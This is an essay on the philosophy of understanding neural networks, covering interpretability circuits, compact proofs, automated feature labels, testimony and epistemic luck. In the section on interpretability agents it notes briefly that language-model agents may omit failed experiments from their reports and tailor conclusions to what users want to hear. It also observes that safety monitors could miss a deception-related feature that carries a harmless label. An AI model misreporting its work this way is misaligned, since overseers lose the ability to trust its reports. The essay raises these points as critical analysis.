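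The list of weights is a much better candidate because, together with the network's design, it determines every activation, every score and the effect of every possible alteration. Philosophers would say, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do, that the network's other properties supervene on these low-level facts, so two networks with the same design and weights cannot differ in anything else about how they work, including whether they use circles.

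The archivist can also use his list to work out what would happen if the network were changed. If somebody asks what would happen if unit 300 always gave zero, he can redo the calculation with a zero in that place and get the right answer. This is a problem for some accounts of understanding as an ability. The review by Sharkey and colleagues defines understanding so that using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its output on arbitrary inputs is enough, and the archivist seems to do that. Hills's longer list of abilities handles the case better, because the archivist can't explain the answer in his own words, and if a colleague asks what removing frequency 52 would do, he won't know which of his numbers to change.

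### Do the missing truths follow from the list?

The reductionist replies that the list leaves out some facts. "The network places the numbers on five circles" is a true statement about the internals, but it appears nowhere among the 225,000 weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of describing a machine that processes information: what it computes and why, the algorithm and representations it uses, and how a physical or formal medium carries out the algorithm. They say that researchers know essentially everything about a network at the third level. The archivist does too, but the circles belong to the second. If the reductionist is right, the first premise is false, and the analyst understands because she knows propositions that the archivist doesn't.

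The objector can answer that these propositions follow from the list. Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies by doing calculations on the weights, and the archivist could do the same calculations without any further information about the network. If he knows the list, perhaps he already knows whatever follows from it.

That would make knowledge far too easy to get. Fermat's last theorem follows from principles that mathematicians had long accepted, but nobody knew it was true until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. We do credit people with knowing some consequences they have never considered. Someone who knows a giraffe's size also knows that giraffes are taller than teaspoons, because she would agree as soon as she was asked. But if someone asked the archivist about circles, he would have to calculate for a very long time before he could answer, and he would have no idea what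 to calculate.

The dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms is a real example. Zhong et al. and Moisescu-Pareja et al. had the weights of the same networks but disagreed about whether one of the networks uses the clock algorithm. At least one team therefore had all the weights and a false belief about what follows from them.

Whether the list of weights settles a because-claim depends on what counts as an explanation, though the archivist doesn't know the claim in either case. On Woodward's theory, one thing explains another if changing the first would change the second in the right way, and the list settles all such questions about the network. But perhaps a correct explanation must also be simple enough for people to use. If so, the list alone doesn't settle what explains the answer 17, because it contains no facts about people.

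So the argument fails in its first form. It does refute the idea that a person understands better just by knowing more facts, but Sliwa was already reluctant to accept that idea.

The reply works only if there are higher-level truths for the archivist to miss, and some networks may have none. Lillicrap and Kording point out that tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules make a player unbeatable, while nobody has found anything comparable for Go despite a long tradition of instructional books. They also reported that nobody could readily shrink networks trained on a standard set of photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not make sense of even the shrunken versions. Those figures are from 2019, and later methods may do better, but some networks, or parts of them, could well have no description much shorter than their weights.

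For such a network, the list really would contain everything. A reductionist would have to say either that someone who had memorised it understands the network perfectly, or that there is nothing to understand beyond what each part does. The second seems right for a network that has merely stored its answers, since it gives a particular answer only because that answer is stored, but less right for one that plays Go brilliantly. Lillicrap and Kording think people need compactness for meaningful understanding, but they leave open that some superhuman intelligence could understand a network that people never will. If so, there is something to understand about the network, even though people can't understand it.

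### What the tortoise won't do

The objector can also give the archivist the missing propositions. Suppose he also memorises the whole series of propositions about 60 plus 70, from the because-claim to the reason the match on the circles explains the answer. He now knows every weight and everything the analyst would write down. Could he still fail to understand?

Lewis Carroll's story about Achilles and the tortoise suggests that someone could know every fact about a network's internals and still not understand it. The tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he won't conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles keeps adding premises to his notebook, and the tortoise accepts each one but never draws the conclusion.

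The archivist's memory could fill up in the same way. He may know that every score is a sum of five cosines, each of which reaches its maximum only at a whole number of turns, and that 17 is the only candidate that gives a whole number of turns. These could be his 225,001st and 225,002nd items, and he might never put them together and conclude that 17 must win. Adding the proposition that they imply this conclusion won't make him draw it. If we added the conclusion itself, he would have one more item but still wouldn't see that it follows from the others.

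Drawing an inference is therefore something a person must do, however many propositions they know. Ryle used Carroll's story to argue this. The story would refute reductionism if reductionism were the view that understanding consists of propositions stored in memory and never used.

But reductionists don't need to hold that view, because some ability to draw simple inferences seems to come with knowing anything at all. If someone said that it was raining and that streets get wet whenever it rains, but never drew any conclusion about the street outside, we would start to wonder whether he believed what he was saying, or even knew what it meant. So Carroll's regress shows that understanding requires an ability, but not that this ability goes beyond what knowledge already requires.

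The archivist is also a poor match for the tortoise, because he draws thousands of inferences for every score he computes and makes no mistakes. Once he has the ladder, an archivist with his normal powers will probably draw the kind of inference the tortoise refuses to draw, and then it is no longer obvious that he fails to understand. Before he had the ladder, he could draw endlessly many inferences from the weights but had no idea which were worth drawing. The tortoise never has this problem, because he has only one inference to consider.

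A single proposition might even have been enough to solve it. "Look at the embedding table as a set of waves" would have been a very good hint, and a hint is a fact that one person can tell another. This supports the reductionist about this network, but it helps less in general, because Nanda and colleagues had no such hint from anyone who had already solved the network, and a network that does something else will need a different one. Seeing which facts matter is the ability that is hardest to replace with further facts, as the question about modulus 112 also suggested.

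### Proofs that get shorter with an explanation

The archivist and the analyst can both establish that the network adds correctly, but he has to run all 12,769 pairs, while she can use the circles to do it with less work. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure how much an explanation helps with this kind of task. They used an explanation of a network to prove that it is right at least a certain percentage of the time, then measured the length of the proof and how close the guaranteed percentage was to the network's actual accuracy.

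Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task even simpler than modular addition. Each network had a single attention step and no layer of units, and each was trained from a different random start. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16,777,216 possible sequences.

The explanation is short. The attention step gives more weight to larger numbers, and the network copies whatever it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 63 gets about 40 times as much as 60. But the margin can be narrow. With one 63 and three 62s, the 63 gets only slightly more than half of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and removing the part of the network that responds to order changed the accuracy by at most about a hundredth of a percentage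 point.

A proof in this setting has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. The second is a record of that calculation for a particular network's weights. The second part is much longer, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. If the explanation doesn't cover some part of the network, the calculation has to use the worst effect that part could have on accuracy.

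They devised 102 strategies for such proofs. One is brute force, which runs the network on every sequence. Another uses only the general layout of the network and the fact that order hardly matters. For example, the network is guaranteed to get the sequence 10, 20, 63, 5 right if it gets simpler sequences right, namely those made up of 10, 63 and 5 or of 20, 63 and 5, with the 5 still at the end. This follows from a mathematical property of the attention step, and it means the proof only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. The other 100 strategies are variations on a shorter proof that also uses the explanation of the attention step. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks.

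| Proof strategy | Operations (rounded) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of the attention step | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also replace two parts of the network by simple approximations | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

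The second proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The next is 16 times shorter again, but its guarantee drops by another 25 points. The fourth row concerns how a proof handles two quantities that depend on the same number. The cruder method assumes the worst value of that number for each quantity separately, even though both can't occur at once. If one of the quantities hardly varies with anything else, a proof can avoid most of this error, which doubles the guarantee without making the proof noticeably longer. So these figures partly measure skill at writing proofs.

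The savings in computation grow with the size of the task. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues put at 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The second proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent.

Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained, meaning those one would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. Brute force leaves about a billion, the second proof about 16,000 and the shorter ones between 4,000 and 8,000, so shorter proofs tended to explain more. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, although this accounted for at most about 40 per cent of the variation.

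### Noise, and the proofs that followed

The shorter proofs lose so much because the explanation is only approximately true of the network. The attention pattern that favours larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, but there are many weak patterns, and they seem to have no structure. Computing the whole attention table and then approximating it by its main pattern leaves only a small error. Approximating each of the matrices that produce the table takes less computation, but then nobody knows how the small errors combine. The proof must therefore cover the worst case, which makes the bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the error itself and the guarantee worthless.

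Simple arithmetic shows why this happens. If 100 errors are each plus or minus one at random, their total is typically about 10 away from zero, but in the worst case it is 100 away. The gap grows with the number of errors. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about the typical case.

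Yip and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem with modular addition. In their main network, the true error of their account of the layer of units was between 3 and 5 per cent, depending on the frequency, but they could guarantee only that it was at most 48 to 70 per cent. (A guarantee of 100 per cent would be uninformative.) They attribute the gap to their own incomplete understanding. Some of the thin rectangles that the layer adds up cover too much and their neighbours too little, and they could not find a way to account for this without much computation.

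Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks learned to combine two shuffles of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation, in which the network treats shuffles as movements of a small set of points in space. An ideal network of this kind would treat all pairs of shuffles alike, just as the clock formula depends only on a + b − c, so one run is enough to check it. The proof then only has to bound how far the real network departs from the ideal one.

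For 45 of their 100 networks, this guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent, in about a third of the time that brute force took. For most of the others the guarantee was zero, and Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks did not work in the way they had proposed. One of the earlier explanations was that each unit treats certain families of shuffles alike. A proof based on it guaranteed nothing for any network. That explanation had survived experiments that interfered with the network, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same experiments on a network for which it could not be true. They don't regard a failed proof as strong evidence against an explanation, though, because someone may have turned a correct explanation into a poor proof.

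People had to write all of these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to produce them automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that redescribes the activity in many layers of a network as combinations of one shared set of features. The attempt used a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The bounds were meaningful for a single layer of units, but for the whole model the errors were again too large. The proof treats each unit as if one feature determined its response, but on average the strongest feature supplied only 30 per cent of a unit's input. A different way of training the crosscoder raised this to 80 per cent, but in the middle layer the resulting description recovered only half as much of the model's performance. As of mid-2026, short proofs about whole language models, even very small ones, were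 possible only in principle.

### What the length of a proof measures

Compact proofs offer a definite way to compare the archivist with the analyst. Yip and colleagues count brute force as no understanding, so by their standard the archivist, unlike the analyst, has none, however many facts he knows.

Wu and colleagues' method also bears on the reductionist's claim that the archivist is missing further propositions. Their program receives the weights and a string of labels marking which set of points each unit works with. The labels follow from the weights, so they add no information about the network, but they cut the average running time from 2.2 seconds to 0.75. The reductionist says something similar about the higher-level truths, which follow from the list but leave a person who has them much better off. But the labels save time only because the program can use them. Adding more labels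 could not have replaced the program, just as Achilles could not replace an inference with another line in the notebook.

Proof length measures how much checking an explanation saves, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accordingly treat it as a test of how accurate and simple the explanation is. It does not measure what a person understands. A student could download and run the program and get a guarantee of 95 per cent without knowing what a shuffle has to do with points in space. Someone else may understand why a network picks the largest number, and why small random errors mostly cancel, without being able to prove anything about the worst case. Wu and colleagues grant that even the explanation whose guarantee was always zero contains genuine observations.

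*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) divides the length of an explanation into two parts. The first covers describing how the network is put together and is the same for everybody. The second covers interpreting the network's components and depends on who is interpreting them. Proof length leaves out the second part, which is small for the analyst, who knows what a frequency is, but large for the hearer, who would need several lessons in trigonometry before the same proof meant anything to her.

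## Can an explanation of a network be understood just by being told it?

Trigonometry lessons consist largely of one person telling another things, so how much can someone come to understand by being told? Philosophers call what people say or write "testimony" when others learn by taking their word for it. Much of our propositional knowledge comes from testimony. For example, a traveller who trusts the guard's statement that the next train arrives at 4.15 then knows when it arrives. If people can't come to understand why something is so in the same way, then understanding why differs from propositional knowledge in at least one respect, which counts against reductionism.

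Boyd (2017) points out in *Testifying Understanding* that the inference has a gap, since understanding might be a kind of knowledge that people can't get by testimony, as some philosophers believe about moral knowledge. But this reply would be awkward for reductionists. They think the analyst understands the network because she knows certain propositions about circles and cosines, and one person can tell another propositions like these.

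### Why telling might not be enough

The standard example is Pritchard's boy, whose father tells him that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The father has some understanding of why it burned down, and the boy has good reason to believe him, but the boy seems to learn only that faulty wiring was the cause.

Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, argued in the 1980s that understanding is essentially a grasp of connections, and that a person has to see a connection for herself. He says a schoolboy can know on good authority that certain lines prove a theorem without seeing how they connect. Linda Zagzebski similarly holds that people have to do the work of understanding themselves. A good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions that produce understanding, but can only hope that the student will then understand.

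Hills instead reasons that understanding is an ability, and that people rarely acquire abilities just by listening. In a passage that Grimm (2019) quotes in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, she observes that hardly anyone learns to swim or ride a bike from a textbook. An expert's advice can help, but usually only together with practice.

In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett agrees with Burnyeat and Zagzebski that nobody can understand something for you, but replies that nobody can believe it for you either, and people still get knowledge by testimony. So having to do something yourself can't be what prevents understanding from being passed on. Burnyeat could respond that a listener who trusts the speaker usually believes what he is told, whereas the schoolboy can trust his teacher completely and still not see how the proof works. That seems right, but it is a point about how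 hard the proof is for him.

Hazlett also doubts that the boy in the burnt house knows why it burned down without understanding why. Philosophers who say so rely on intuition to judge that he doesn't understand, but on a theory, the standard account of knowing why, to judge that he knows. The boy could just as naturally say, "I know it was the wiring, but I don't really know why the house burned down." This is a fair complaint about the example's wording, but it leaves the argument from testimony mostly intact, because the father still has something his son lacks, and telling his son the cause didn't supply it.

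### What a prepared hearer can get from one word

Grimm thinks that when someone late for a meeting is asked why and answers "Traffic," that single word is enough for the person who asked to understand why their colleague was late. He thinks the examples in this debate have been one-sided. Philosophers have compared passing on an understanding of quantum mechanics by talking with passing on the fact that a certain university is in the Bronx, so understanding naturally looked harder to pass on than knowledge of a fact.

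Grimm also thinks that knowledge is harder to pass on than it looks. In his comparison, philosophers have tended to assume that a speaker hands over knowledge like a corkscrew, and understanding like a box of corkscrew parts that the listener must assemble. But suppose Carlo, who knows some linguistics, tells Robin that phonemes can take variant allophones. If Robin has never heard the words "phoneme" or "allophone," she doesn't come to know this. Even "There isn't any food, let's order a pizza" takes some assembly, since the listener has to work out that the speaker doesn't mean there is no food anywhere. Grimm therefore thinks that knowledge and understanding both pass easily to a listener who is ready for them, and hardly at all otherwise.

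Boyd explains that almost anyone is ready to understand some things, while others are easy only for people with a certain background. In his main example, a baseball pitcher deliberately throws four bad balls, which lets the batter walk to first base. A friend explains that this batter is very good and the next one is poor. Someone who knows the game well may only need to take in the sentence to understand, because she can fit it into a web of connections she already grasps. Someone who has never watched baseball would have to build some of that web first.

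It is hard to deny that the baseball fan learns and understands why the pitcher did it from what her friend says. But her friend didn't give her the web of connections behind it. Grimm accepts this about the traffic case, where the listener already understood how traffic makes people late. He also accepts that gaining understanding probably takes a different kind of work from gaining knowledge. A listener gains knowledge from a sentence by recovering what the speaker meant, but to gain understanding she has to piece connections together. The hearer who was told about the circles has recovered the speaker's meaning but has hardly started to piece the connections together.

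Boyd and Grimm refute the claim that understanding never comes from testimony, but their examples involve listeners who could already make the connection. Hills could accept all these examples and say that the listener already had the necessary abilities, while a reductionist could say that she already had the necessary further knowledge. Grimm concludes that studying testimony alone can't settle how understanding is related to propositional knowledge. I think he is right, since both sides can explain why the same sentence helps one listener more than another.

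### Reading a paper about a circuit

To examine that preparation, suppose the hearer and the analyst each read one sentence from a paper, saying that a network multiplying modulo 113 treats every number as a power of 3 and adds the exponents on circles. Both trust the paper and can repeat the sentence. If a colleague asks how the network multiplies, they will give the same correct answer.

The analyst can also infer much that the sentence leaves out. The powers of 3 start repeating after 112 steps in this arithmetic, so the circles have 112 places, not 113. She remembers that a circle of frequency 14 therefore can't separate numbers 8 places apart. Since 3⁸ is 7, such a circle can't separate any answer from 7 times that answer. For 81 times 7, it would give the wrong candidate, 14, the same score as the right answer, 2. If the network has a circle of this frequency, other circles must break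 the tie. She may also notice that zero is not a power of 3, so the network needs another way to handle it.

Nobody told the analyst any of this, and the hearer can't work it out from the same sentence. Part of the difference is clearly that the analyst knows more facts, such as that the powers repeat and what a frequency is. But she also thought to ask how many places the circles have, and no fact in the sentence prompted that question.

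A mathematician who knows all about powers and waves but nothing about neural networks, if given the sentence, will probably see the connection between 2 and 14 faster than the analyst did. However, he may not realise that training settles on a few frequencies, or that a network can get some sums right from memory, so he would struggle to predict what damage to a real network would do. Like most people who read papers on circuits, he is prepared to answer only some what-if questions.

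A good paper contains much more than one sentence and can make up for some missing background. It can also come with code for the reader to experiment with. Barez and colleagues published their survey of interpretability with notebooks that reproduce key findings, to help readers build intuition. A reader might predict the effect of removing a circle, run the code and find that she was wrong. This gives her the practice that Hills thinks telling usually can't replace, but she is then no longer relying on testimony alone.

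### Labels written by language models

In all these cases the explanation comes from a person who understands the thing explained. Interpretability researchers now also use explanations that no person wrote. A large language model can have millions of features, far more than people could study one at a time, so researchers get other language models to label them. Barez and colleagues describe the classic procedure, most of which goes back to work by Bills and colleagues in 2023:

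1. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes the model's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They do this because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.
2. A language model reads passages that strongly activate one feature and writes a label for it, for example that the feature responds to Python code that handles files.
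3. Another language model receives the label and some new text, and predicts how active the feature will be.
4. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity. A high score counts in favour of the label, while a low one sends the feature back for another attempt.

The third step tests what a label can convey. The second model has to use a short description to make predictions about text that the description doesn't mention, as the analyst did with the sentence about exponents. It can do this only because its training already covered Python and files, so a label can score well and still mean nothing to a person who has never seen code.

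The score also depends heavily on the test passages. Suppose a feature is active on exactly 10 of 100 passages. Those 10 are Python code that handles files, and the other 90 are ordinary prose. The label "computer code" is much too broad, but it predicts every case correctly and scores 1. If 20 of the prose passages are replaced with other kinds of code, the label wrongly predicts activity on those 20, and its score falls to about 0.51. An experimenter who never includes other kinds of code won't discover the mistake.

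A more basic limitation is that the score concerns only what makes a feature active, which Sharkey and colleagues treat separately from a component's effects later in the network. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature can have a sensible interpretation even if the network doesn't use it in later computation. So a label with a perfect score may give us no information about why the model produced its answer. A safety team that examines only features with alarming labels may also miss one that contributes to deception but has a harmless label.

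Automation makes some errors worse. When one model writes all the labels, a systematic fault in that model can affect the whole catalogue, whereas a hundred human researchers would make somewhat different mistakes. The result also looks thorough, which tempts people to trust it too much. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating the labelling with different models, intervening on some of the features to check their effects, and planting features designed to fool the procedure. They also want human experts to review a random sample, such as 5 per cent. For a catalogue of a million labels, that would mean reviewing 50,000 and leaving 950,000 that nobody had looked at. At five minutes per label, one expert would need about two years of full-time work to review the sample.

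### Agents that investigate and report

Researchers have since gone beyond labelling single features. Barez and colleagues survey work from 2025 and 2026 in which language models act as agents that choose interpretability tools, run experiments and draw conclusions. Some of this work automates the explanation of whole circuits, which people used to do themselves even when a program had found the parts.

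Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example of such an agent investigating a model that conceals a gender bias. The agent first trains a probe, a simple classifier, to read information about gender from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model might not be using it. The agent therefore uses the probe to change the activations and checks whether the model's answers change. It also chooses which layers and positions in the text to examine, so a person only has to read the conclusion.

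An agent's access to a network's internals may contribute less than it appears to. Other agents work only from behaviour, using the answers to earlier prompts to choose the next ones. According to Barez and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues found in 2026 that current mechanistic tools gave interpretability agents no clear advantage. These tools included the activation oracle, a model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. An agent's report can therefore sound mechanistic even when most of its evidence came from prompts and answers. Readers can check which experiments support each claim.

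Language models may also leave failed experiments out of their reports, and they may adjust their conclusions to what the user seems to want. This second habit is a particular problem here because Boyd's account implies that a good explanation should fit what the listener already knows. A language model can rewrite a report for a beginner or an expert on request, but a reader can't easily tell whether it has adapted the report to what she knows or to what she wants to hear.

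### Who understands when a machine explains?

Suppose a safety team accepts a catalogue of a million feature labels, all of them true, and has good reason to trust the procedure that produced them. Does anyone now understand why the model behaves as it does?

A reductionist should say no. The team has the file but knows only the labels that someone has read, plus the general fact that the file is reliable. Reading more labels wouldn't help much, because each one describes what a feature responds to, and even a million of them need not include a claim about why the model gives any of its answers. Sliwa could allow that the labels rule out some explanations, and that a diligent reader would understand slightly more.

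The ability view gives the same answer for a different reason. Someone on the team can look up a feature, but she can't tell from its label what the model would do without that feature. Under the looser definition from Sharkey and colleagues, an engineer might count as understanding if she searches the catalogue for toxins and suppresses the features she finds, but Hills would also want her to handle a case that isn't in the catalogue.

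On the mental-model view, the catalogue is incomplete because it names a million features without showing how they are connected. Grimm's kind of understanding needs those connections, since they show which features change when another one does. Even if a later program added every connection, the result would be far too large for anybody to think with.

The people who designed the procedure can explain why a given feature got its label and what would change if they tested it on other passages. This is an understanding of the procedure rather than of the model.

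An agent's report is different because it can include claims about why the network behaves as it does and how its parts are connected. A reductionist will say that a reader who comes to know those propositions understands the network just as she would from a paper by Nanda and colleagues. Hills and Grimm can agree if the reader is well prepared, though Hills will judge her understanding by what she can now do, and Grimm by the model she has formed.

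The agent may not understand anything itself. Boyd assumes, for the purposes of his argument, that a speaker can pass on only what she has, which would rule out an agent that lacks understanding as a source of it. But he also mentions Jennifer Lackey's view that people learn from a speaker's words rather than from her state of mind, and he sees no reason why they couldn't gain understanding that way too. Lackey's view fits the multiplication example better, because the analyst would have drawn the same conclusions about 2 and 14 if a machine had written the sentence.

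The positions differ on whether a reader who keeps going back to the agent gains understanding. She has read its report on a new network that adds, and she can repeat it. Whenever a colleague asks what would happen without one of the circles, she asks the agent, which always answers correctly. Each answer gives her one more proposition about why the network behaves as it does. If understanding is just a matter of how much of this she knows, hers grows every time. Hills would say that she still can't draw the conclusions herself, and Grimm would say that she has collected answers without forming the model that would connect them.

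Hills and Grimm seem to me to have the stronger argument. An engineer who loses access to a network can still say what removing a circle would have done, but this reader, if she loses access to the agent, is in the same position as the hearer. A reductionist can reply that the agent should have taught her the general rule for removing a circle, and I agree. But she would still need to recognize when the rule applies, and with an agent always available she has little reason to practise.

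## Does understanding need the truth and justification that knowledge needs?

An agent's report on a network can be false, or true only by chance. On the traditional analysis, someone who learns an explanation from the report knows it only if she believes it, it is true, and she has good grounds for her belief that don't depend on luck. Understanding may require less. If she can understand why a network answered 17 without meeting all these conditions, her understanding isn't knowledge, however many other facts she knows.

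### Believing the explanation

Wilkenfeld argues that understanding doesn't require full belief. In his example, which Hannon quotes, Richard, a skilled scientist, investigates why the Challenger space shuttle exploded. He rightly suspects that seals called O-rings failed in the cold. But a cover-up then exposes him to so much false evidence that he is only about 30 per cent confident in this explanation. Wilkenfeld thinks Richard still understands why the shuttle exploded, because he has a detailed model of how an O-ring failure would have caused it.

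Hannon doubts this, because if someone asked Richard why the shuttle exploded, he would either give the wrong cause or say that he didn't understand it. Hannon adds that nobody can understand why the shuttle exploded without believing that it exploded, so understanding requires belief just as knowledge does. But this doesn't help reductionists, because they think understanding why the shuttle exploded means knowing that it exploded because the O-rings failed, and Richard doesn't believe that.

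Hannon's point about what Richard would say is stronger, and it also applies to networks. Suppose a researcher has correctly worked out the disputed middle step in a network that adds. She then reads papers by two teams that reject her account, and her confidence drops to 30 per cent. She can still say what removing a circle would do if she is right, but if a colleague asks what it will do, she has to say that it depends on whether she is right. She understands a mechanism that the network might have, which is less than understanding why it answered 17.

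The philosophers Catherine Elgin and Finnur Dellsén think that understanding requires acceptance rather than belief. Accepting a theory means adopting a policy of using it as a premise. Dellsén imagines a physicist who uses string theory to explain many things without believing it, in a world where it happens to be true. Researchers often work this way, adopting an explanation as a working hypothesis long before they believe it. But a reductionist can say that the physicist understands string theory's account of the world and has not yet decided whether it is true.

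### Finding the right explanation by luck

Kvanvig imagines a dyslexic reader of an error-filled history of how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America. By sheer luck, she misreads every error as the truth. Kvanvig thinks the reader can understand the subject. Her beliefs must be true and must fit the evidence she has, but it doesn't matter whether that evidence came from a reliable source, because the distinctive feature of understanding is how a person fits the pieces together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grimm, Khalifa and others find it implausible that anyone could come to understand the world through such luck.

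Pritchard takes a position in between. Suppose a neighbour tries to deceive you by inventing a story that faulty wiring burned the house down, and by chance the wiring really did cause the fire. Pritchard calls this Gettier luck and thinks you neither know nor understand why the house burned down. Now suppose you instead ask an honest fire officer who has investigated the fire, but everyone else you might have asked would have given you a plausible but mistaken explanation. Pritchard calls this environmental luck. He thinks you understand why the house burned down but don't know why, because knowledge requires that you could not so easily have been wrong.

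Hills agrees with him about environmental luck. In her example, every pupil in a history class except one has a very inaccurate textbook. The lucky pupil reads that Napoleon was well organised, tactically astute and ruthless, and concludes that he was a great general. She can explain why he was, and why Wellington was a good commander too. Hills thinks this pupil understands, but doesn't know, why Napoleon was a great general.

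Grimm replies that once the details of such cases are filled in, the person has either both knowledge and understanding or neither. A case that Hannon takes from John Hawthorne supports Grimm. Six children each receive a book, and only one of the books names the right capital of Austria. Someone who saw this and had to say which child knows the capital would naturally pick the one whose book said "Vienna", even though she got that book by luck. If that child knows the capital, the lucky pupil may well know why Napoleon was a great general. Khalifa also holds that luck affects knowledge and understanding alike. Reductionists don't need to settle whether environmental luck destroys both or neither, as long as it doesn't destroy just one.

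Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo tested this in 2018 with a story adapted from Grimm. Becky watches a blacksmith called John hit a chestnut with a hammer, and the chestnut explodes. She concludes that the hammer blow did it. She doesn't know that the anvil is hot enough to make chestnuts explode by itself, or that John is timing his blows against the heat as a game. The story had four versions:

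| Version | What happens | Becky's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | John usually strikes just before the heat would act, and does so now | True |
| False belief | John strikes just after the heat has made the chestnut explode | False |
| Lucky environment | John usually strikes too late, but this once he is early | True, but nearly false |
| Matching hallucination | Becky has accidentally eaten a hallucinogenic plant, and what she hallucinates happens to match what John does | True by coincidence |

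Each participant read one version and rated either Becky's knowledge or her understanding. The two ratings did not differ significantly in any version, and luck had little effect on either. In 2014, Colaço and colleagues found that members of the public are also willing to say that a person knows something in standard cases of environmental luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts the 2018 experiment, together with a 2019 study by Carter and colleagues, as mixed support for the claim that people think understanding is compatible with luck.

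The chestnut result helps reductionists a little, but it is a poor guide to understanding networks. Everyone already knows how a hammer can burst a chestnut, so knowing why it burst and understanding why hardly differ, even when luck is not involved. They do seem to differ for the hearer.

### Keeping an explanation despite contrary evidence

Hills also thinks understanding can survive evidence that would destroy knowledge. In another version of the Napoleon case, all the textbooks are accurate, but a teacher whom the pupil considers extremely trustworthy tells her that Napoleon was not a great general, only because he dislikes Napoleon. She keeps her opinion anyway. Hills says the pupil no longer knows why Napoleon was a great general, since she has good evidence that he wasn't, but still understands why he was, because she can explain and compare as well as before.

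Hannon doesn't share this intuition. He thinks the pupil may only believe she understands, and that genuine understanding is incompatible with dismissing a source she trusts. A reductionist could also reply that the pupil still knows, though she is being stubborn. The case depends on her being unreasonable, because if she responded sensibly to the teacher and lost confidence, she would be in Richard's position.

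In Dellsén's example, Alice has failed every school assignment this year. She then meets geometry for the first time and proves Pythagoras's theorem without help. The proof feels to her just like her earlier failures, so she has good reason to think it is wrong. Dellsén says that she clearly understands the theorem but has no justification for believing it. Hannon answers that Alice does have a justification, because she grasps how the theorem follows from other facts of geometry, and that her poor record casts doubt only on whether she grasps this.

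Hannon's answer works for geometry but not for networks. Someone who sees that each line of a proof follows from the previous ones has seen why the theorem is true. But she can see how positions on circles could produce the answer 17 without seeing that a particular network produces it that way, because a network that used the pizza method or memorised its answers would also output 17. To be justified in believing that the network uses circles in this way, she needs evidence from its weights or from experiments on it. If a reliable colleague then tells her that the experiments were faulty, she can't rebut this by appealing to the mechanism's elegance.

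### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Researchers who study circuits have a practical reason to worry about luck. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the field's tests identify a single explanation of a network's behaviour, using networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. One task was XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

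Méloux and colleagues examined two common ways of finding an explanation. In the first, a researcher looks for a circuit that gives the right outputs by itself, then works out what its units compute. For one XOR network, they found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each. That makes about 45,500 explanations of a network with only four possible inputs. In the second, a researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for parts of the network that correspond to its steps, so that changing a part has the same effect as changing the corresponding step. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the network. The number of explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

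The network is too small to contain 85 separate mechanisms, so these explanations can't all be entirely different, but they can differ in important ways. One way to compute XOR is to check whether at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case in which both are. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. If a researcher silences the part that detects two 1s, a network that uses the first method will wrongly output 1 for that pair, whereas a network that uses the second method has no such part to silence. Someone with the wrong explanation would therefore give wrong answers to what-if questions, even though she predicts all four ordinary outputs correctly.

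Several explanations of a network can sometimes all be true. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) objects to the common assumption that every network has one true division into parts. Biologists explain the same animal by its organs, cells and molecules, without thinking that only one of these explanations can be right. Which description is most useful depends on whether a researcher wants to control a network, predict it or detect deception. So two interpretations of a circuit might both be correct if they describe the same process at different levels of detail.

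A network might also compute XOR twice and combine the results, so that either computation would pass as a complete circuit. Someone who has found only one of them has part of the truth, but she will wrongly expect the network to fail without it.

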